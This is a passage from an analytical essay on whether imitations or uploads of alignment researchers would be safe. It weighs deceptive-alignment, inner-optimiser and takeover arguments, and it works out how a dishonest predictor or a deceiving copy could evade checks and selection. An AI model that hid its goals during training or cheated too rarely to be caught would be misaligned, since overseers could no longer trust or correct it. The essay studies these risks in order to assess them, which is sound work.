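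This reply makes the argument less plausible but doesn't settle the matter. Under the Solomonoff prior, an explanation that is 20 bits longer than another gets about a millionth of its weight. The argument therefore depends on whether specifying the beings takes more bits than directly specifying what makes a world important and exploitable. Intuition is a poor guide here because a very short program can produce complicated creatures, and neither side has counted the bits. For systems that people could build, the argument is probably the least worrying of the six, because a real neural network has far too little computing power to simulate a world full of scheming beings.

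### Planners inside the predictor

The other three arguments suppose that an imitation contains an inner optimiser. Two of them come from Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) is his reply to people who want a superintelligence that has no goals and only answers questions. He argues that such a system needs goals to decide how to think, since it has to plan how to gather knowledge and pick out good answers. Someone who says it is half past seven doesn't seem to be pursuing a goal, but her answer depends on a watch she bought to tell the time and on skills she has practised since infancy.

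Cohen and Hutter apply this to imitation and call it the attention director argument. To predict a human well, a system may have to choose what to pay attention to, and it must make these choices with the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve with control of all the world's resources. So the part of the system that directs attention, which the authors call a subagent, would try to take control of the world to predict better.

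They answer that this depends on what the subagent believes its choices can affect. Suppose it has to decide whether to concentrate on the word "Friday" in an email or on the sender's name. It needs some model of what follows from each choice, and the authors compare two:

Model N: choice → computation → prediction

Model M: choice → state of one computer on Earth → everything which that computer affects, including the prediction

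Both models can include a lot of knowledge about the Earth, because the subagent is helping to predict people who live there. They differ in whether the subagent's choices can change the Earth before the prediction is finished. In Model N they cannot, and nothing that happens afterwards matters to the subagent, because its only goal is for this prediction to be accurate.

The authors argue that the subagent would end up with Model N because it explains the past equally well and is simpler. Engineers build computers so that a running program does not disturb its surroundings. Side channels, which are unintended physical routes such as radio noise from a chip, sometimes exist. But the subagent would have to exploit one for the first time, and it would not look for one while it believed its choices had no outside effects.

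Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M needs rules that Model N does not, even though a good model of the Earth already includes the computer, and therefore the subagent and all its effects. To make a choice, an agent has to compare actions it will take with actions it won't, but a complete description of the Earth contains only the actions that really happen. To predict what would follow from a different action, the subagent has to find the right computer in its model of the Earth and change that computer's state. The laws of physics do not specify how to do this, so Model M needs additional rules for it.

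Yudkowsky pointed out in *Dreams of Friendliness* that no computer is really isolated. A spinning hard drive pulls very slightly on everything around it, and in a chaotic world even this could eventually have large consequences. But the subagent would never see those consequences, let alone learn to control them, so they give it little reason to adopt Model M.

The reply seems to succeed for a system that learns from old records, because nothing it does in training can change what the humans did. It is weaker for Cohen's version, which keeps learning during use. That system's actions affect which questions the humans receive next, so it would gather evidence that its outputs change the world. Having this evidence is still far from having a goal of controlling the world, but Model N would no longer explain all of the system's observations. The reply also has little bearing on Yudkowsky's original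 argument, which was about a superintelligence that rewrites its own code, not a program that predicts the next keystroke.

Yudkowsky's other argument, from a message he posted in January 2023, is that a system that can simulate a human doing mathematics or working out how to reach a goal contains the ability to do those things itself. In Cohen and Hutter's version, this "rational subroutine" would conclude that the best way to reach its goal is to take control of humanity, and would then do so.

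They reply that a plan does nothing until something carries it out. A planning subroutine takes a goal, the available actions and their effects, and returns a list of actions. Suppose the imitated human wants to manufacture computers by sending emails and using a bank account. The subroutine can return a perfect list of keystrokes, but no computers will be made unless the keystrokes reach a real email program and a real bank. A plan could carry itself out if its actions were changes to the memory of the computer running the subroutine. But an imitation has no use for such plans, since the humans it imitates don't act by changing that memory.

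This reply is convincing. Someone could still connect the imitation to a real email program, as Cohen's proposal does, but then it would send the emails that a human would send. The reply is less convincing in its further claim that the subroutine only has to plan as well as a human, who is somewhat lazy and does not use every available resource. That would be true if imitating a person took no more ability than being one.

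### Why predicting a person can be harder than being one

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (April 2023), Yudkowsky argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists the number 8,633 followed by its two prime factors, 89 and 97. The writer chose the primes and multiplied them, which takes a few seconds. A model predicting the page from left to right has to work out the factors from 8,633, which takes longer. If the primes have several hundred digits, the writer's computer can still multiply them easily, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find them from their product.

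Much ordinary text is hard to predict for similar reasons. A scientist knows how her experiment turned out before she types the results, but a model has to predict them from the description of the method. She may also have spent an hour on a sentence, while the model gets only a limited number of computation steps per word. Her mistakes are hard to predict too. She makes them without trying, but *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* points out that predicting which ones she will make requires knowing her very well. An actress playing her could reproduce every mistake without being as error-prone herself.

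The general difficulty is that the writer knows what is in her own head and the model does not. Let h be the text so far, s everything in the writer's head that affects what she does next, and a her next action. She is in one particular state s and simply acts. A model has to consider all the states she might be in:

P(a | h) = Σₛ P(s | h) × P(a | s).

For example, suppose the researcher with the draft to review has a 95 per cent chance of declining if she has promised Friday to her son, and a 20 per cent chance if she has kept it free. From her earlier messages, a model estimates a 75 per cent chance that she made the promise. It should then put the chance that she declines at 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.20, or about 76 per cent. She doesn't need to make this calculation, because she remembers whether she made the promise. In reality the number of possible states is astronomical, and working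 out which ones fit the text could require more intelligence than she has.

People disagreed about how much follows from this. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* concludes that a model trained on such a task would be unlikely to think as humans do. One commenter objected that the post shows only that the training task is prediction, not that the resulting models are predictors rather than imitators. Another pointed out that almost any task rewards more skill than humans have. Chess does, for example, but this alone does not tell us how good a particular program will become or how it will work. Yudkowsky himself wrote that GPT-4 was still less intelligent than a human in many ways.

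The difference in difficulty weakens Cohen and Hutter's claim that an imitation needs only human-quality reasoning. A model might improve its score by becoming much better than humans at inferring what people know and want. But this doesn't show that the model would have any goal beyond predicting well, and even a brilliant inference about the researcher's promise to her son has no effect on the world until the model outputs a word. So the rational subroutine argument fails to show that imitations would cause extinction, although it is right that a good imitation of an ordinary person could have abilities the person lacks.

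### A planner that waits for the end of training

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, sets out the deceptive alignment argument, which Cohen and Hutter adapt to imitation. Suppose training could produce either of two networks. One works out what a human would do and outputs that. The other contains an inner optimiser, a planner with a goal of its own. The planner knows that it is part of a program on Earth, that training will alter it whenever it imitates badly, and that its outputs will one day affect the world. It would imitate humans perfectly during training to protect its goal, then try to take control once in use. Both networks would get the same training score, so the developers could not tell from the score which one they had.

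Cohen and Hutter first object that the 2019 paper's examples involve reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its own actions. They do not think anyone should draw conclusions about imitation from them. (The paper itself claims only that deceptive alignment might happen.)

They also doubt that the planner would have the necessary beliefs. Like the attention director, it could treat each prediction as a complete world that ends when the computation does. It doesn't need to believe that anything lasts beyond the next adjustment, or that a program running next year would be itself. It couldn't learn what to identify with from any amount of physics, and existing planning programs seem to work well without identifying with anything.

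This part of the reply is weaker for imitations of alignment researchers, which matter most here. An alignment researcher writes about training, deployment and deceptive AI all the time, so an accurate imitation of her has to represent these ideas in detail. The planner would then only have to apply them to itself. As the authors say, nothing in training clearly rewards this step, but it is a much smaller step for a network that already represents the ideas.

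Their other reply is that the planner could not protect itself from training. To imitate well, the network must contain some part, the imitator, that works out what a human would do. During training, the planner always just lets the imitator's answer through, and they remark that a rock could do this equally well. Training should therefore replace the planner with something that always lets the answer through, or put its share of the network to better use, such as spotting cases that the imitator gets wrong.

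The planner can't prevent this. After each example, the training algorithm adjusts an enormous number of values in the network, including those that make up the planner. To stay the same, the planner would have to behave so that all of its own adjustments came out at zero. Its only sensible choice is to let the answer through, because interfering would make the answer worse and training would then change the planner even more. But even then, the adjustments will almost certainly not be zero.

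The planner and the imitator might share the same values, in which case training could not simply remove one and leave the other. Cohen and Hutter expect the planner to fade even then. They compare this to what happens in a network that has learned to recognise both the subjects of pictures and the artists on recordings. If its developers keep training it only on pictures, it will gradually get worse at the recordings. But they admit that this is "not a knockdown argument", because it depends on the network's design and nobody knows what future designs will be.

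It also depends on how long training continues and how much the network still has to learn. Training favors repurposing the planner's share of the network only while that share has a better use. Once the imitation is about as good as it can be, the adjustments from different examples mostly cancel out, and a planner that has lasted until then might last indefinitely. The reply therefore makes deceptive alignment less likely in imitations but does not rule it out. Of the six arguments, this is the one developers have most reason to test for.

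### Large neural networks

Cole Wyeth, who wrote *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, wants researchers to build safe imitations, but he doubts that very large neural networks would be safe by default, partly because of Yudkowsky's point about prediction. He is not sure that a network more intelligent than the human it imitates would have any long-term goals beyond prediction. But he worries that such a network, like an actress, might stop playing the part in new situations, whereas a simulation of the person's brain would respond as the brain would.

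This is a more modest worry than any of the six arguments, and Cohen and Hutter's replies do not remove it. Cohen and Hutter show that various takeover stories are unlikely, but they assume that an advanced imitation will imitate well wherever people use it. Whether it does so out of distribution is an empirical question about neural networks. Wyeth considers this a fairly conventional machine learning problem and expects progress. A commenter on his essay was sceptical, having heard of little progress despite researchers' years of struggle with the problem.

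Wyeth proposes that developers train an imitation from scratch instead of adapting a huge existing model, so that it probably won't start out much more intelligent than the human even if his other precautions fail. He also wants them to make sure that it never has to predict anything except the human, which he considers the hardest part of his plan to get right. Cohen's household partly achieves this. If the people read the results of an experiment on their screen, the imitation receives those results as an observation too, and only has to predict what the people type next. It still can't see what they are thinking, which is why Wyeth wants to give it brain recordings.

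He also expects pure imitation to be less competitive than current methods, which train a very large model on text and then use reinforcement learning to make it more capable. A laboratory that uses only imitation may therefore fall behind one that also uses reinforcement learning.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to imitation learners. They think reinforcement learning agents that plan over long periods pose a real extinction risk, because developers train them to be as competent as possible rather than as human as possible. They want regulators to restrict these agents and mostly leave imitation learners alone, partly so that a dispute about the safer systems doesn't delay rules for the dangerous ones.

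Few leading AI systems would qualify for the lighter treatment. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all of today's most advanced language models as reinforcement learning agents that started out as pure predictors. To keep such an agent from going astray, developers commonly penalise it for behaving too differently from the original predictor. They measure the difference by KL divergence, which is large when the agent often does things to which the predictor assigns low probability. The paper shows that this penalty is no longer reliable when the predictor is a Bayesian imitation of someone trustworthy, meaning one that weighs different hypotheses about what that person would do.

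An honest imitation could still leave room for bad behaviour. If an agent always takes a particular action, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the imitation gives to that action. Suppose a trustworthy person would take some harmful action once in a billion times. If the penalty were calculated from her actual probability, it would be −ln(10⁻⁹), or about 20.7. But if the situation is new and the imitation's prediction is uncertain, it might give the action a probability of 1 per cent, and the penalty would be only about 4.6. An agent with a strong enough incentive would accept that penalty and take the action, even though the person almost never would.

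A laboratory that trained an imitation of an alignment researcher and then rewarded it for solving problems would probably get more research from it, but could no longer rely on Cohen and Hutter's argument to show that the system was safe.

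## The case that an inexact imitation loses the safety of its original

Cohen and Hutter's argument applies to imitations that are hard to tell from a human. Years earlier, Yudkowsky had doubted that developers could make such an imitation without first building something dangerous. In March 2018 he wrote a critique of a plan by Paul Christiano, and MIRI published it with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs.

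Christiano's plan, which he called capability amplification, starts with AI agents that imitate people, each working for a day at most. Many of these agents divide up a problem that none could solve alone, and a new model then learns to imitate the whole group. Christiano hoped that developers could repeat this to make increasingly capable systems without losing the good intentions of the people first imitated.

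Yudkowsky liked the idea behind the plan because an exact imitation of a human has the same alignment as that human, and he was willing to trust some humans, including Christiano and Shulman, with enormous power. But when he objected that perfect imitation would take a lot of resources, Christiano's answers suggested that the plan didn't need it. Yudkowsky therefore wanted to know how quickly an imitation loses its original's alignment as it becomes less exact.

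### X and only X

Suppose developers want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can run each candidate program on thousands of scrambled cubes, count its moves and train on the resulting score. But a program with an excellent score might also switch parts of the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends out mobile phone signals, which would not change its score.

Yudkowsky used X for the property that developers can easily check and Y for any harmful extra. The developers want a program optimised only for X, but they can't write a score for that because they can't list every possible Y. He expected this to help reckless teams, who could train on a score for X immediately while careful teams were still solving new problems. He thought such difficulties could easily add two years to a safe project.

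Exact imitation avoids the problem. If a decent programmer would never hide a transmitter in her code, neither would an exact copy of her, so nobody has to search the code for one. Christiano agreed, but described the danger slightly differently. In his view, training optimises an agent only for X, but the resulting agent may have its own goal, Y, and its actions then serve both.

### Three ways to be inexact

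How much protection an inexact imitation gives depends on the way in which it is inexact, and Yudkowsky compared three possibilities.

An imitation's outputs could be unsafe even if they differ only slightly from the original's. Suppose the researcher would write a program of 10,000 characters, and her imitation writes the same program with 20 characters changed, making the two 99.8 per cent identical. Random changes would probably make the program crash, but changes chosen by something intelligent could disable a password check. Yudkowsky expected a guarantee based on this kind of similarity to fail very quickly against a clever adversary.

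Alternatively, the imitation might behave exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points. Yudkowsky thought developers would have a pretty good guarantee of safety if they knew for certain that this was the only difference. A slightly less intelligent Christiano might need more moves to solve the cube, but he still wouldn't hide a transmitter. However, no training score measures whether a copy has lost only intelligence.

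The last possibility is an imitation that merely passes the Turing test, in which a human judge talks to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Passing shows only that the judge noticed no difference. Yudkowsky concluded that passing gives no protection against any Y that a human cannot detect, including many lethal ones.

His comparison shows that the size of an error is a poor guide to its danger. A random mistake by an imitation will usually make it somewhat less competent, but a much smaller mistake can be disastrous if an inner optimiser chose it. So the disagreement with Cohen and Hutter is largely about whether training would produce such an optimiser. If they are right that it probably wouldn't, many inexact imitations would be less competent than the original but not treacherous.

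### The dilemma

Yudkowsky argued that exact imitation is generally harder than superior performance. A program that beats Shusaku, the nineteenth-century Go master, only has to play well, but one that imitates him has to play so much like him that a scholar couldn't tell the difference. People are much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A system that learned to imitate a human exactly would have to be able to represent something equivalent to an entire human brain, and he didn't see how such a system could be less than a superintelligence.

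Developers who insist on exact imitation need a superintelligence before they can start. They have no reason to trust it, and other teams could have built dangerous AI by then. A weaker system is enough for inexact imitation, but the copy may not be aligned even if the original is. In notes on the exchange, a reader called Eli adds that inexact imitations are either not very intelligent or open to the X-and-only-X problem.

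Yudkowsky also considered whether developers could use an untrusted superintelligence to make the imitations and catch it cheating. In an earlier conversation, as he understood it, Christiano had suggested training a million different predictors, comparing their predictions and checking disagreements against real people. Yudkowsky worried that a dishonest predictor could cheat too rarely for this to work. Suppose it gives a harmful message of its own choosing a probability of one in a million, and takes that probability evenly from all the messages the human might really send. Each time the developers check a real message, the honest predictor will have given it a very slightly higher probability. After n checks, the odds against the dishonest predictor have grown by a factor of

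(1 − 10⁻⁶)⁻ⁿ ≈ e^(n/1,000,000).

A million checks multiply the odds by only about 2.7, and it takes about seven million to reach 1,000 to 1. If a group of imitations sends a billion messages that the predictor could usefully corrupt, the predictor will corrupt about a thousand. Yudkowsky estimated that developers sorting through a million predictors would need 14 million checks, possibly for each bad predictor. Each check takes a day of human thought, so 14 million would take about 38,000 person-years.

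He then listed what would make him take the plan seriously. Developers must be able to make imitations with the degree of imperfection the plan allows, D, before some other AI ends the world. These imitations, and imperfect imitations of groups of them, must robustly keep the goodness of the originals. Together, they must also be powerful enough to do something decisive about dangerous AI. Developers also need a way to get faithful imitations out of powerful systems they don't trust, preferably with no more than about 100 trustworthy people and a slowdown closer to twentyfold than a millionfold. He didn't think any value of D met all these conditions.

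The dilemma applies to learned imitations. People who make an upload get its details from a scan, so they don't need a superintelligence to work out what is in the original's mind. The dilemma returns if the scan leaves gaps that a learning program has to fill.

### Christiano's replies

Christiano agreed that nobody could rely on perfect imitation, but said that his plan had never depended on it. He expected his imitations to make many mistakes. He thought misalignment came from particular kinds of optimisation, not from imperfection itself, so he wanted to design the training so that an imitation could be much less intelligent than its original without becoming dangerous.

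Christiano hoped to solve the X-and-only-X problem in two other ways. One was informed oversight, in which a smarter system, made up of agents from the previous round of the plan, examines an agent's actions for harmful side effects and has some access to the agent's thinking. For example, the agent might share part of its network with a model trained to explain what the agent is doing. The other was to look for situations where an agent would behave especially badly, or to prove that there are none. He thought that both would be hard, and that if either was impossible, his plan would probably fail.

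He was less worried about the arithmetic. He guessed that a small, fixed number of checks per bad predictor would be enough under plausible assumptions, though he gave no derivation. He accepted that a millionfold slowdown would be hopeless, and thought that even a tenfold one would almost certainly doom the plan. By then he had mostly given up on large collections of predictors and preferred methods for looking inside a single one.

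These replies defend Christiano's plan, but they mostly concede the objection as it applies to copied researchers, because the plan's safety comes from oversight and from control over how the agents are trained. A laboratory that ran an inexact imitation of an alignment researcher could not assume the imitation was safe just because the researcher is. The laboratory would also need tools for inspecting the imitation's thinking, which are among the things people want alignment researchers to invent.

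Progress since 2018 gives Christiano more support on another point. Yudkowsky thought it would be a "pretty huge ask" for an AI to imitate humans well enough to stay intelligent and good. Language models are very inexact imitations, yet they do useful work and usually agree with people about everyday right and wrong. This is some evidence that even a very inaccurate imitation can keep ordinary decency. The evidence is limited because a model can answer a moral question correctly and still behave differently when it has something to gain.

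### Whether a safe imitation costs more than a dangerous AI

In the 2019 discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, Wei Dai argued that imitations accurate enough to be safe are much rarer among possible programs than human-level AI. Many programs are highly capable, but only a few of them also closely match particular humans, so training is likely to find a dangerous program first. The data for imitation are also harder to collect. A program can learn chess by playing against itself, but it can learn how a household would answer an email only from emails that people have answered.

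Cohen thought imitating humans was about as hard as reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning agent has to model the world, which contains humans, while an imitation has to model humans, who themselves model the world. The agent also has to plan, which takes additional time.

Dai replied that a dangerous AI can decide what to ignore. To defeat people, it might need to model their strategic reasoning, but it could ignore quirks such as how a picture reminds someone of a childhood holiday and subtly changes her answer. An imitation has to use computing power on such quirks because its developers don't know which of them they can safely omit. Cohen answered that the imitation only has to predict what humans do in situations it will meet. He also expected an imperfect model to get the quirks wrong first, and thought these errors would be safe.

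He granted that AI can master chess, and perhaps driving, with much less knowledge of people than an imitation needs. But he thought that taking over the world requires predicting how people would respond to a threat and what would make them suspicious. If h is the amount of training needed to predict people well, he thought a dangerous AI would need h + d, where d is a small extra amount for learning to take over. Dai's view implies that an AI could be dangerous with less than h, for instance by finding a way to kill everyone that doesn't depend on fooling them.

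Dai granted the point about strategy for the sake of argument but raised another objection. A safe imitation needs an accurate model of human values, whereas a dangerous AI only needs to know that humans have different values from its own and would probably resist. Cohen gave four reasons to think that moderate errors about values would not be catastrophic. Two of them, mentioned earlier, were that indifference to human life would be an extreme error and that imitations would share human laziness and common sense. The first is a convincing reason not to expect extinction, but a weaker reason not to expect a lasting tyranny, because modeling a human as enjoying power would not be an extreme error. The second holds only if the error leaves the laziness and common sense intact.

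Cohen also argued that the imitation could not detect any errors left after training. An imitation that knew how its values differed from a real human's would have to contain an accurate model of the human as well as its own inaccurate one. The accurate model alone would be simpler and predict better, so training should select it. This makes deliberate deception less likely, but the undetected errors could still include terrible values, which people who hold them usually don't regard as errors.

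His remaining reason was that the people in charge could reward imitations for tasks that humans can do, and a reasonably happy imitation would have to be very unlike a human to organise a rebellion against everyone's interests. How reassuring this is depends on how many imitations there are. Cohen was sure that seven billion would be enough to police the world, because each could watch one person, and thought a thousand might be enough. He compared controlling seven billion imitations to governing a large population, a problem he said people have solved before. Dai replied that no solution has been very robust, and that governing so many minds might corrupt the people doing it.

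The history of language models partly supports both Cohen and Dai. Today's most capable models were first trained to predict human text, so Cohen was right that imitation is a practical way to get general ability. But developers did not have to copy anyone accurately to get it, as one would expect from Dai's argument.

### Missing memory

The danger of an inexact copy also depends on what makes it inexact. An upload might be unable to form lasting memories, as davidad feared. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a sceptical essay from 2026, notes that most attempts to simulate brains have this defect, and that such a copy may behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes.

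A copy that soon forgot what it learned would probably still have the researcher's values, but it couldn't act on many of them. If it discovered at ten o'clock that an experiment was dangerous and forgot this by a quarter past, it might run the experiment while meaning no harm. A laboratory could give the copy written notes, but the copy would have to trust whoever kept them.

A copy with slightly wrong rules for learning may be worse than one that can't learn, because it would seem healthier. Patients who have lost a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, which suggests that the fast processes behind a single thought are fairly robust. Slower changes seem more delicate. Antidepressants alter how people process emotion, benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories, and a difference of one amino acid in an enzyme called COMT measurably affects thinking style. According to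 the essay, a copy with faulty learning rules would therefore probably resemble someone who has taken a drug for a long time, recognisable but with a changed personality.

This supports the fear that a copy could keep its original's competence but lose some of her character. The comparison with drugs is also partly reassuring, since millions of people take antidepressants and very few of them stop caring whether other people live. The main danger is that wrong rules might push a simulated brain into states that no biological brain can enter, because we can't learn about those states from experience with drugs.

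### Gaps filled by machine learning

If researchers cannot measure how some part of the brain works, they might train a neural network to replace it, adjusting the network until the whole simulation behaves sensibly. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that this makes the result less trustworthy, because it is easier to find a component that works than the one the human brain uses. The essay gives the hypothetical example of a copy that is just like a human over 30 seconds but learns in an inhuman way, so its mind gradually becomes stranger.

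A short test would not reveal the problem, and a copy running at a thousand times human speed would pass the 30-second mark in 0.03 seconds. Sandberg described a related risk in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*. Researchers who keep adjusting a simulation's settings until it matches their recordings can get an excellent match without noticing that the model is bad.

A commenter on the essay about harmful research suggests why an inexact imitation might lack values in particular. The commenter argues that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs roughly the same learning algorithm throughout, so scientists who understand one piece of it understand much of the rest. Innate drives such as compassion come from a different part of the brain, which the commenter calls the Steering Subsystem. It contains a few thousand groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as keeping track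 of loneliness. Researchers carefully describe about ten more groups each year, and at that rate 3,000 groups would take 300 years.

If this is right, researchers could reproduce a person's ability to learn long before they could reproduce what makes her kind. They would be tempted to fill the remaining gaps with whatever made the copy work well. The commenter hopes to avoid this with faster mapping of the whole brain, which would show scientists which groups to study first. The division between learning and drives is still a hypothesis, and a complete scan might copy the drives without anyone understanding them. But it gives the best explanation so far of how a copy could lose values and keep competence, instead of losing some of both. (Such partial copies could also help other people to build dangerous AI, which is a separate objection to the research.)

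### Choosing among possible humans by results

A laboratory could also distort a copy by being too selective. Suppose its model can imitate any of a huge number of possible researchers. The laboratory draws a million at random, gives each the same alignment problem and keeps the one whose answer scores highest. Suppose also that one possible researcher in 100,000 would deceive the laboratory about her results, and that a skilful deceiver always scores better than an honest researcher.

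The million candidates will include about ten deceivers. The chance that they include none is

(1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹⁰,

or about one in 22,000. The top scorer is therefore almost certainly a deceiver, although each candidate, taken at random, was 99.999 per cent likely to be honest. If the laboratory had drawn only 1,000 candidates, the chance of choosing a deceiver would have been about 1 per cent. This is the X-and-only-X problem again. The score measures how good the answer looks, and the more candidates the laboratory searches through, the more likely it is to find one who is good at making answers look good.

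The result depends heavily on how much deceit improves the score. Suppose instead that honest candidates' scores follow a bell curve, and deceivers' scores follow the same curve shifted upwards. If the shift is one standard deviation, which is a typical difference between a candidate and the average, the top scorer of the million is a deceiver less than 0.1 per cent of the time. A shift of three standard deviations raises this to about 29 per cent, and a shift of four to about 84 per cent. Selection by results is therefore most dangerous where judges are easy to fool. Alignment research may be such a field, because a convincing but false solution can look better than an honest report of partial progress.

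The laboratory could reduce the risk by picking at random from the 1,000 highest scorers instead of taking the best one. Even if all ten deceivers were in that group, it would pick one only 1 per cent of the time, though it would give up some ability. The same risk applies to Salamon's suggestion of varying an upload's biology or education and copying whichever version works best. Even if each version were only slightly altered, repeated selection could favour the ones that had learned to please their examiners.

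### Copying structure

Someone who copies a brain's structure tries to reproduce a person's behaviour by reproducing its causes, so they need to know which causes matter. In the uploading dialogue, davidad recounts a standard argument for ignoring most of the brain's chemistry. People react too quickly for chemicals to drift far, so all signalling must be electrical except across the tiny gaps between neurons. In living tissue, the relevant voltages exist only across membranes. On this argument, a scan has to capture the membranes and the gaps, but not the DNA inside each cell.

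He added that knowing the shapes of the membranes is not enough. The membranes contain at least dozens of very different kinds of protein, which respond to signals in different ways, and he thought much of a person's memory lies in how densely certain proteins are packed at each connection. He was about 70 per cent confident that these proteins would be an obstacle, and about 30 per cent confident that researchers would also have to learn the behaviour of glia, brain cells that support neurons and may do some slow computing of their own.

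The argument from reaction times applies to quick actions like catching a ball, but it doesn't account for how a year of work changes a researcher's mind. Learning over hours and days depends on slower chemistry, including the production of new proteins. If a scan left this out, the resulting copy of the researcher could be convincing for half a minute and then develop the memory problems described above.

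On Christiano's view of where misalignment comes from, structural copying has an important advantage because its errors are not selected for improving a score. If technicians measure a protein density wrongly, the mistake might make the copy confused, irritable or ill, but it is unlikely to make her pretend to be well. This advantage shrinks as researchers correct more of the copy by training her to behave properly.

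### Training on brain activity

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth proposes training an imitation on brain recordings, as a compromise between copying structure and copying behaviour. The recordings are meant to make prediction so easy that training would not push the imitation to become more intelligent than the original.

In the earlier example of the review request, a model with only the researcher's emails had to infer whether she had promised Friday to her son, and it put the chance that she would decline at about 76 per cent. If the recordings show that she did make the promise, the model can raise this to 95 per cent without any difficult inference. In the ideal case, the recordings completely determine her next action, and Wyeth hopes that training would then settle on simulating her.

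However, if the model receives a recording from a tenth of a second ago, her brain may already have chosen the word "Sorry" and begun to move her fingers. The model would only have to read that choice from the recording, and would learn nothing about how she chooses. Wyeth therefore wants to use older and older recordings as training goes on. With a recording ten seconds old, the model has to complete a sentence she has started to plan. With one an hour old, it has to continue her thinking by itself, including whatever she has learned in that hour.

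The plan is least certain at this last step. A model that imitates a person who is still learning has to learn how she learns, which is why Wyeth wants a better theory of continual learning. Current instruments are another obstacle. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* notes that measurements of a living brain average over thousands to millions of neurons, and that many different learning rules could produce the same measurements. Wyeth's model can predict the next email without the brain's exact rules, but it may need something very close to them to have the same values as the researcher after ten years of work.

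When commenters raised the general difficulty of new situations, Wyeth answered that if this problem could not be solved, he thought it could be made to limit an AI's abilities as much as its alignment. That would be a safeguard, since an imitation that failed in a new situation would lose its abilities along with its alignment. However, a model can often detect its bad reasoning about the world from failed experiments and crashed programs, but it gets no comparable signal when its values have moved slightly away from the researcher's.

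### Training on behaviour alone

A model trained only on behaviour has the least information about why a person acts as she does. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* considers an extreme case where developers use about ten episodes of reinforcement learning to make a powerful AI act exactly like a particular alignment researcher. Ten episodes can select a character that the AI can already imitate, but they can't teach it much about the researcher. Its behaviour in circumstances she has never faced will depend almost entirely on its earlier training.

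Much more data would help in familiar situations, but researchers want to use imitations in very unfamiliar ones. Dai asked Cohen what would happen if someone questioned an imitation about a childhood that its training data never mentioned. It would presumably invent some memories, and might later notice that they were inconsistent. Dai also pointed out that an imitation put in charge of other imitations would probably suspect that it was one too, which no household in the training data would have had good reason to do.

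Cohen replied that the relevant question is what the real humans would do if they came to suspect the same thing, and that well-adjusted people would not kill everyone, however strange their circumstances became. This is a good answer if the imitation generalises as a human would, and an upload with the right structure might, because it has the same brain. But whether a model trained on behaviour generalises that way is in dispute, and Cohen's reply assumes that it does. Many different models can fit a household's typed answers, and only some of them would react to the discovery as the household would. Developers who have only those answers cannot tell which kind of model they have until the imitation makes the discovery.

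## The case that even an exact upload is not existentially safe

An exact upload would have none of the defects that Yudkowsky feared in inexact imitations, so anyone who trusted the original could trust the upload at first. But laboratories want uploads so that they can run them fast, copy them and give them important work, and a person who is trustworthy in ordinary life may not stay trustworthy with that much power.

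Some people would accept the risk. In the critique that MIRI published in 2018, Yudkowsky called Christiano and Shulman "reasonably aligned" and wrote that he was pretty much okay with somebody giving them "the keys to the universe", and that he would expect them to hand the keys back later.

Wyeth divides this kind of trust into two claims. Weak upload sufficiency means a typical upload cares at least a little about its original. Strong upload sufficiency means an upload can be almost perfectly aligned with its original, to the point of serving the wishes the original had before the scan and wanting nothing special for itself. He is confident of the weak claim and thinks the strong one is approximately true of some people but not others. His evidence is mostly introspection. He expects that as an upload he would be sentimental about his original, and that both would want to protect the same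 family and prevent the same disasters.

An upload and its original would still have some conflicting wishes. If a researcher wants to prove a theorem herself, scanning her produces two people who each want to be the one who proves it. Wyeth also expects trouble if the original makes the upload work constantly for no reward, since the upload might try to take back the life it remembers as its own.

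Both claims concern only the upload's attitude toward its original. The upload of a tyrant could satisfy strong upload sufficiency and still be a disaster for everyone else. An argument for existential safety therefore needs a further premise about how an upload would treat other people.

### Power over other people

Roger Dearnaley, in *3. Uploading*, warns readers never to assume that humans must be aligned with human values because they have them. Two people who want the last seat in a lifeboat are rivals because they have the same desire. If humans were aligned with one another, he argues, nobody would have invented locks or police. Caring about somebody else's desires as much as one's own is unusual enough to have its own name, love. He grants that most people have a conscience and a sense of fairness, so they are generally not quite as badly misaligned as an AI that cares only about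 making paperclips, but he considers them far from well aligned. He would want a being with absolute power to have no self-interest, a standard no human meets.

Existential safety doesn't require that much, since a researcher can be vain, greedy and unfair to her rivals without coming close to killing everyone. Dearnaley's argument becomes more worrying when he adds self-improvement. In his example, someone uploads early and raises her IQ to 1,000, but she is as helpless as everyone else against a person with Stalin's morals who has also uploaded and reached 10,000.

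He also considers whether virtual dictators would be content with virtual palaces. Real dictators want security, admiration and obedience as well, and they hardly ever retire, because someone who has made enough enemies cannot safely give up power. This is a good reason to doubt that uploads would return control of the universe once they had it.

One of Wyeth's readers had a related fear that people would run private servers full of uploads and do whatever they like to them. The reader thought democracies are stable partly because citizens could overthrow the government, and that governments would gradually stop defending the rights of uploads, who couldn't revolt from someone else's server. Wyeth answered that people will think hard about a plan once uploading looks practical. That may be so, but the reader's argument also applies to humans with bodies if uploads come to run the economy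 and the police.

The history of autocrats is poor evidence about how safe an upload would be. Dearnaley observes that hardly any autocrats have been good for their citizens, but admits that they may be a biased sample. Most of them fought for power, whereas a laboratory could copy someone who never wanted it. The record also understates the danger in one respect, because every dictator so far has had a selfish reason to keep most of his subjects alive: he needed soldiers, farmers and tax collectors, which an upload with enough copies and machines would not.

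Nobody has yet held power of this kind, so any estimate of how likely a particular researcher is to abuse it is a guess based on how she behaves without it. Even if a hundred people had held such power and none had abused it, the true rate of abuse could still be about 3 per cent, because at that rate a hundred people in a row would avoid abusing it about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

### Conditions that no human has met

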